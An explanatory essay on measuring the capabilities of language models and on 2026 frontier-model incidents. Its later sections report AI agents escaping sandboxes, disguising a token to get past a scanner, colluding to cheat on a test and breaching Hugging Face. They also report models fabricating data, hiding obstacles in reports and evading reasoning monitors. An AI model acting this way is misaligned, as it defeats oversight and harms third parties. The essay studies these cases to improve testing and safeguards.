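| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| A longer sentence found by a program | 82.0% |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | 93.0% |

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that automatically searches for better prompts. The program found a sentence that worked better than the one that became famous.

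The five words contain no arithmetic and the weights did not change, so the model could already carry out the steps when it scored 17.7 per cent. But the comparison doesn't show that it could solve the problems without the extra forward passes that writing out the steps provides. Results from prompts with solved examples are even more ambiguous, because a model may learn something from the examples.

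Testers had little reason to expect that adding a sentence to the prompt would improve a model's results. According to Kojima and colleagues, the original work on step-by-step reasoning used solved examples and did not report how models performed without them. The model had no better basis for predicting the improvement, because a sentence's effect isn't recorded anywhere until someone tries it.

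Part of a gain can also come from how testers extract the answer. In another task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each flipped it or left it alone. With the added sentence, its score rose from 12.8 to 91.4 per cent, but a score of 12.8 on a question with two possible answers suggests that many replies were not in a usable form. When the researchers asked for the answer with a different phrase, the model scored 53.8 per cent without the added sentence and 87.8 per cent with it. The same change of phrase made little difference on MultiArith, where the model scored 22.7 per cent without the added sentence and 79.3 per cent with it. On one set of common-sense questions, adding the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent.

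### Rewards from a coin toss

Further training can also draw out an ability, though it then becomes harder to tell whether the model already had it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers improved it by 29.1 points.

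A model can't learn which answers are right from random rewards, so the result looks like evidence of a hidden ability. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues suggested that the training was bringing out reasoning the model had learned earlier. They pointed in particular to its habit of writing Python code, which it did in about 65 per cent of its answers before the extra training, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90 per cent or higher.

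These figures allow a rough check on how much of the gain the habit could explain. They imply a starting accuracy of

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4 per cent

If the model had written code every time, but been no more accurate when doing so than before, it would have reached 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code would therefore account for at most about half of the improvement. The rest would have to come from better answers, both with and without code, or from something else.

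In a revised summary from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. They argue that clipping favours behaviour the model already shows often, even when the rewards carry no information. They now say that such gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Other researchers have questioned whether the ability was there at all, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the model, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, were written after the model's training data ended. On those problems, the false or weak rewards changed its score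 by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Most Llama and OLMo models also gained little from random rewards or got worse.

The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, made the untrained Qwen model much less accurate. Some of the later gain may therefore have made up for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, report starting scores that differ from official or standardized ones. If they are right, the model had an ability that the initial tests missed, but an ordinary prompt would have shown it.

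*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because its training data is not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It also rejects clipping as a sufficient explanation. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Equal scores and unequal prospects

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems to reduce the problem of memorized answers. They also compared saved copies of one OLMo model from different points in its training. Two copies each scored 3.5 per cent, so a tester would have judged them equally bad at the task. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent.

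The correct rewards may have taught the second copy the skill instead of revealing it, so Mao and colleagues also trained with random rewards. One copy from a late stage of training started at 13.5 per cent accuracy, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, though four of the runs produced most of the gain. This was the largest average gain among twelve copies from that stage. The copy that did worst lost an average of 11.8 points.

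In a further test, researchers replaced the training problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23 per cent. The model must have responded to the instruction, since neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any mathematics.

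The best runs call for some caution, because identifying them requires checking the answers, which brings back information that the rewards left out. Mao and colleagues also concede that the change may be superficial, with the model producing correct answers more reliably but gaining no new understanding. Either way, training changed the weights, so these experiments show what a model can do after a short course of training, rather than what it could already do, as Kojima's sentence showed. A developer who releases the weights has to consider both, since other people can train them further.

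### The same model with different software

By 2026 the software around a model, called a harness, could matter as much as the wording of a prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input.

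The higher score shows that Astra's weights are enough for nearly everything the benchmark measures when combined with this software, but not that they would be enough with simpler software. The lower score doesn't show that Astra lacked 37 points' worth of ability. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but it is a poor guide to the most a user could get from Astra.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with what the software around it does. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a system around a small model with 1.2 billion weights to find nine flaws they had planted in a program. The full system found all nine. Without the system's hand-written components, the same model found none by a strict check and two by a looser one. The perfect score was therefore evidence of the system's ability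 but very little evidence of the model's own. The paper also cites a comparison of public harnesses on 89 tasks, in which one fixed model's pass rate ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness.

A score also depends on what the tester counts as success. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The three estimates differ in how they treat attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

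The same set of attempts can produce different success rates depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent if the tester leaves those tasks out. Cheating shows that a model can find a way around the task, but doesn't show whether it could have done the work. To find out, the tester has to close the loophole and run the task again.

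### Why a pass tells more than a failure

Passing a test without cheating shows that a model has an ability under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might still pass with a different prompt or different tools. The 17.7 per cent score in Kojima's experiment was accurate, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model was bad at word problems. Models can also underperform on purpose, because of an instruction or their training, which makes failure even weaker evidence that they lack an ability.

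The same asymmetry applies to what a model says about itself. If an assistant says it can fix a bug in one attempt with its current tools, a single failed attempt refutes the claim. If it says it can't fix the bug, a failed attempt is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, because another prompt might have worked. One success would refute it. The Qwen model was wrong in this second way. It denied detecting planted concepts until Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed its prompt.

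An assistant's claim that it can do a task can be refuted only if the assistant states the conditions. Otherwise it could respond to any failure by saying it would succeed with better tools, and nobody could show otherwise. A programmer who wants a claim she can check should therefore ask the assistant what it can do in the current session, and in how many attempts.

### A formal version

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, derives a similar asymmetry from what a tester and a model can each tell apart. In one example, a judge marks twenty worked solutions, two for each final answer from 0 to 9. One solution in each pair has valid reasoning and the other has flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answers, so it cannot tell the two solutions in a pair apart.

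A model can hide an ability by ignoring a distinction it is able to draw. Suppose one model reads both the reasoning and the answer, while a second reads only the answer. The first can ignore the reasoning and reply exactly as the second does, so the judge can't tell which of them has the extra ability. However, a model can't act on a distinction it doesn't draw. If a third model mistakes every 8 for a 3, it has to treat the two digits alike, so a judge that tests it on both will catch the error.

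A tester can refute a model's false claim that it can tell an 8 from a 3 by showing it both, but a model that falsely claims it can't tell them apart can behave in every test as though the claim were true. Mahran also shows that a model that confuses the two digits cannot discover this by looking at them separately, since they look the same to it. An honest model asked for its limits could list tasks it has failed, but not distinctions it has never noticed.

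The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The model carries no memory from one test to the next, and the same input always gets the same reply. Any random choice counts as part of the input.
- The model either tells two inputs apart completely or not at all.
- The tester tries every relevant input, which is rarely feasible.
- Before a failure can count as proof of a missing distinction, the model must be cooperating and must know which distinctions the tester draws.

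Real models often choose their words partly at random, so the third model might get both numbers right by luck. Mahran shows that the chance is at most 1 in 4. If the model says "8" with probability *p* whichever number it sees, it says "3" with probability at most 1 − *p*, and *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 1/4. Testing each number three times reduces the chance to at most 1 in 64.

The theory concerns distinctions, which are necessary but not sufficient for completing a task. For example, a program that copies its input preserves the difference between every pair of problems but solves none of them. Mahran also proves only that a model with finer distinctions could pass for a weaker one, without showing that any real model has the skill to do so. The result is therefore more useful for identifying what a test can't rule out than for predicting how models will behave.

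### How repeated failures can become evidence

A developer can reply that nobody demands proof of absence in other fields, and that an ability is probably missing if several good teams try different methods with plenty of computation and all fail. This argument is reasonable, and its strength depends on how likely each method would be to reveal the ability if it existed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and that each method would reveal an existing ability 60 per cent of the time. If the methods fail independently of one another, the probability that the model has the ability after *n* failures is

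0.4ⁿ / (0.4ⁿ + 1)

The probability that the model has the ability is 29 per cent after one failure, 6 per cent after three and 1 per cent after five. But suppose the methods share a blind spot, so that an existing ability has a 10 per cent chance of escaping every method the developer knows. The probability is then almost 10 per cent after five failures, and it never falls below 9 per cent however many more of these methods she tries. Before 2022, a tester who tried a hundred ways of asking for the answer directly would have had such a blind spot.

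If a model fails 100 times with one prompt, its true success rate with that prompt is probably below 3 per cent, but testers have to try other prompts to learn whether those work better. Fine-tuning is a different kind of attempt because it changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. A success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, since the training examples may have taught the model the skill, but a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill than another failed prompt would be.

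Developers can also measure how well their methods work by testing them on an ability they know a model has. Mahran describes an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompts alone could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but they needed fine-tuning to recover one model's ability to write code. Developers can use the figure from such trials in place of the assumed 60 per cent, although an ability that researchers have suppressed may be easier to recover than one nobody has seen.

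### What to report and how much margin to leave

Readers of an evaluation can't judge a failure without knowing how hard the testers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and found that many leave this out. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among the full texts of papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2 per cent reported whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They did not repeat the tests on newer models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change.

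Small shortfalls in a test can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine features of a test, such as tools and reasoning, that each fall slightly short of the best available. If each retains 95 per cent of the model's performance and the losses are independent, the test measures 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent, of what the model could do. At 90 per cent each, it measures 39 per cent. Real losses are not independent. For instance, extra reasoning may make up for missing tools.

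Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items for authors. Judging by the cases above, a report should at least give the exact model, date, full prompt, harness and reasoning setting. It should also state how many attempts the model had, how much computation it could use and how the testers scored cheating. If the report claims that a model lacks an ability, it should also describe the elicitation methods that failed, including any fine-tuning, and how well they had recovered known abilities. Without this information, readers can't distinguish an ability that is probably absent from one that nobody looked for carefully.

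Even a careful tester may miss an ability, so developers can add a safety margin. Suppose a developer would consider a model dangerous if it completed 50 per cent of a set of tasks. If better elicitation has typically raised earlier models' scores by 20 points after release, she can start adding safeguards when a model reaches 30 per cent. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. Twenty points would have been far too little for Kojima's word problems, where adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score by 61 points.

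The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, and to reduce the risk that a test understates an ability or that the model deceives the testers. The listed methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds, tools and more computation. Signatories must match the effort that malicious users could realistically manage, as well as the tools and scaffolds of the product in expected use. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a margin for abilities that their tests may have failed to elicit.

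A developer who planned to sell Astra with better software but tested it only with a simple harness would not meet this standard. But the state of the art includes only known methods. In early 2022, a developer could have met such a standard for arithmetic without trying the five words that drew out the ability.

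## What developers learned once frontier models were in use

Even a developer who uses every known elicitation method tests a model only in situations that somebody thought to create. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI described several models that surprised people late in development, in one case after employees had begun to use the model for real work. The companies chose what to publish in these case reports, but the reports usually give enough detail to tell whether the surprise came from an ability nobody had measured, a tendency nobody had noticed, or a fault in the test.

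### Security skills without security training

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a large increase in scores on many benchmarks. The company gave access only to selected technology and security firms because it worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Yet Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's own security testers called the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, since finding an attack largely involves working out why a program fails on a strange input, which is also an ordinary programming skill.

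But an ability that nobody trained for can sometimes be expected. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and kept building harder tests as the models improved. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. So testers were already looking for this ability in April 2026, and the surprise was how much of it Mythos had.

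One of the Institute's tests is a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (saved copy) of the model did so in 6 of 10. As in the earlier example of a 50-step task, a small increase in the success rate per step, here from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent, could explain this. The difference may also be luck, since two copies that each succeeded 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

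The Institute explicitly told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Its results are therefore evidence of a capability, but they don't show how often the model would attack without such instructions.

### An ability that OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI also knew which ability to look for in GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity, and no earlier model had gone beyond High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

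On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level.

An ability near the top of a test's scale can be hard to measure. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much further the ability extends, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating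 system, and it broke through the defences of both.

These successes show that the ability exists, at least in the less restricted version that OpenAI tested. Whether two systems count as "many" is a judgement, and OpenAI says it based that judgement on the whole investigation. In this case, the type of ability is known but its level is not.

Astra's tendencies were harder to establish than its abilities. After the break-in at Hugging Face described below, OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute came to a different conclusion on 28 September. It found that Astra broke safety rules more often than its predecessors, according to an AFP report in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên,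 *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* (2026). The Next Web gave figures for one of the Institute's simulations, in which the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to attack surrounding systems (OpenAI's test) | 56% | 0% |
| Completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task (the Institute's test) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

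Both sets of figures could be correct, because the two tests used different conditions. The second measure also requires the attack to succeed, so a more capable model could score higher on it without making more attempts. OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its authorized scope, and OpenAI's test may have resembled that training more closely than the Institute's did. A developer who saw only the first row would have far too favourable a view of the model.

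### A model that kept trying

After testing a model that could work on its own for very long periods, OpenAI let some employees use it in the spring of 2026. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs its code. The new model often kept looking for a way around those limits, as OpenAI reported on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

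In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a company messaging service, but the contest's rules called for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. Because the sandbox blocked external access, it spent an hour searching for a vulnerability, found one and uploaded its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

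In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the token in two, disguised the parts and rejoined them while its program was running. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that approved actions one at a time was likely to miss the purpose of the sequence.

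OpenAI's existing tests had missed a propensity, persistence, which can also reveal a capability. Suppose each attempt to leave a sandbox independently has a 2 per cent chance of success. A model that gives up after one attempt has only that 2 per cent chance of escaping, while one that makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance. The earlier models' failures showed that they had stopped trying, but gave little information about whether they could have escaped.

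OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and changed the training. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training on this skill helped the model keep to its limits. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The replays could not reproduce the original runs exactly, and they covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

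### Agents that left their test

The best-known case of 2026 began in July, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which requires each agent to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI expected the agents to work separately and without internet access. It used weaker safeguards than it does for its public products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

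OpenAI described what happened on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents had turned an internal service for installing software into a message board, found ways onto the internet and shared them with one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model.

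METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and within four hours they had a method of cheating on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, because they had read about a stricter public version of it. This extra work was unnecessary, since OpenAI's own version checked only the answer, which most of them already had.

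The incident involved a fault in the test, a propensity that OpenAI had underestimated and a capability that depended on cooperation:

- The agents were not isolated, so a score would not have measured what any one of them could do alone. The test also gave them no good way to stop. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group.
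- Training had reinforced some of the behaviour. When OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings had become more frequent.
- The agents pooled their discoveries and computation, which let them do more together than any one of them could have done alone.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, then carried on, so failing to recognize what they were doing can't explain all of the behaviour.

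Some of the evidence was visible to OpenAI. The first message dates from 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed some of the flaws, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but agents soon found new ways out. A security alert led to the discovery on 19 July. Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Evidently, one part of a company can know things about a model that the people deciding how to use it do not.

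### When tests worked, and when help made no difference

Internal tests can also reveal a problematic propensity before the public has access to a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as an improved successor to GPT-6 Astra, but it dropped the plan in late September. According to AFP's report in Thanh Niên, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its permitted scope or for how it told users about the work it had done. Nobody can say how much harm the release would have caused, and incidents over the summer had already shown OpenAI what to look for.

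In November, OpenAI released a later version, which it describes as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This differs from overconfidence about a future task, because the model already has the relevant information and doesn't report it. The system card also reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to interpret.

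An ability that looks dangerous in tests may also make little difference to the people who use it. In a randomized trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from language models. Of those with this help, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, and there was no significant gain. If the groups were about equal in size, this is a difference between four people and five. Such small numbers can't rule out a modest benefit or harm, but they are evidence against the idea that a model could easily make most beginners competent in a laboratory. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

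The trial measured what a person and a model could do together. A model may explain a procedure correctly and still be of little use to someone who has never handled the equipment. But the agents in ExploitGym achieved more together than a test of a single agent would have suggested.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused any internal work with Astra that lacked stronger security, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent. A precautionary threshold like this triggers safeguards when a dangerous ability is a serious possibility. Astra's safeguards began 25 days before OpenAI confirmed the ability.

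A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the ability, *H* the harm to expect if it does and nobody takes precautions, and *C* the cost of the precautions. If the precautions would prevent the harm completely, they are worth their cost when

*qH* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*H*

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of a precaution, a developer should take the precaution once the probability exceeds 2 per cent. Tests could not lower the probability that far if they shared a blind spot like the one in the earlier example, where it stayed above 9 per cent after any number of failures. In practice nobody knows the harm, *H*, with much accuracy, and real precautions prevent only part of it.

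A precautionary threshold lets developers apply safeguards before tests confirm that a model has an ability, but those safeguards also hinder some harmless uses. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. Developers also have to specify in advance which abilities the thresholds cover. A company with thresholds only for biology and cyberattacks has no reason to stop for a dangerous skill it did not anticipate.

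### A limit based on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that would not depend on such a list. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's measurements of how well its models predict text after their initial training. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token, and OpenAI calculates it on a fixed sample of its own internal code. If *L* is the loss and the logarithm is natural, *e*^(−*L*) is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token:

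| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive use of written reasoning |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last range but does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

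OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that companies agree on a level of loss, combined with other measurements, that they will not pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. The range in the table is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit, as Exame notes in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He did not name a first limit or a date.

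Such a limit could stop development before anyone had identified the next dangerous ability, but it could also miss large improvements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that the published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Much of the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning before answering, and a loss limit would hardly have registered it. Pachocki accepts that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

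Comparing companies is also difficult because each uses its own data. Microsoft's AI chief objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it.

A single number also doesn't show how performance differs between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's coding agents as uneven at AI research. Even if the industry agreed on a limit, a developer would still need separate tests for each kind of work.

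### Limited access and monitoring

Developers can learn more about a model by giving it to a small group first. Anthropic provided Mythos Preview and $100 million in credits to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large organizations, and to more than 40 smaller or less prominent partners, so they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to Astra's advanced security functions first, and more defenders access later.

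Limited access can reveal failures in real work while there is still time to withdraw the model, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model. But a small group will probably not see a rare failure. If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 sessions, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it won't occur in 1,000 sessions, but it should occur about 100 times in a million. Limited access also keeps the model from defenders who were not selected. And it starts too late for some risks, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

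Monitoring can also cover internal work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an OpenAI system in which classifiers first read the model's activations at every token. If they find something suspicious, more expensive automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

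A monitor can detect behaviour that no earlier test produced, including a sequence of individually harmless steps, but not an ability that the model never uses. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it monitors, and people also have to investigate its mistakes. If 10 sessions in a million involve a serious violation, and a monitor catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

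Much of the system also depends on what models write in their reasoning. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that in some tests the new model evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it reached that view by testing them afterwards, when it knew what the agents had done.

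### Incident reports and safety cases

Developers can learn from one another's surprises only if somebody publishes them. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour quickly, even before explaining or fixing it, and released its first six reports. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes them. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol was writing notes during training so that it could continue a long task later. Some historical data was unavailable, and the model wrote that the next stage should make it up and "be transparent only if asked". A developer who read the notes could see the gap that the final answer would hide, but asking the model only about the finished work might not have revealed it.

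Incident reports can alert other developers to a behaviour they have not thought to test, but they are less useful for estimating how common it is. One of the six reports describes 27 summaries in which an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its limits, but readers would need to know how many summaries the company examined to calculate a rate. Publication may expose weaknesses that others can exploit, and a company that reports voluntarily can leave out its most embarrassing cases.

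Independent investigators can partly correct for this. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to examine how an agent's reasoning developed, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would also need extensive access to a company's systems, which is a drawback for a developer that wants to keep its methods secret.

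A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the developer has to make that argument before taking the next step. For the July tests, one premise would have been that agents could not communicate or reach the internet. Observations from late May contradicted this, so an honest review should have stopped the tests if the reviewers knew about those observations.

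OpenAI adopted part of this approach in August, when it began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. The company said the cost and delay to its research were great. Pachocki now wants developers to have agreed on how to challenge the safety cases for more capable models by the time anyone uses them.

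A safety case can only be as good as its evidence about the model. A developer might cite Astra's clean record in OpenAI's own test as proof that the model stays within its task, and a reviewer who had not seen the UK results would have little reason to object. A useful safety case would therefore include the conditions of each test and which new observation would require the developer to stop.
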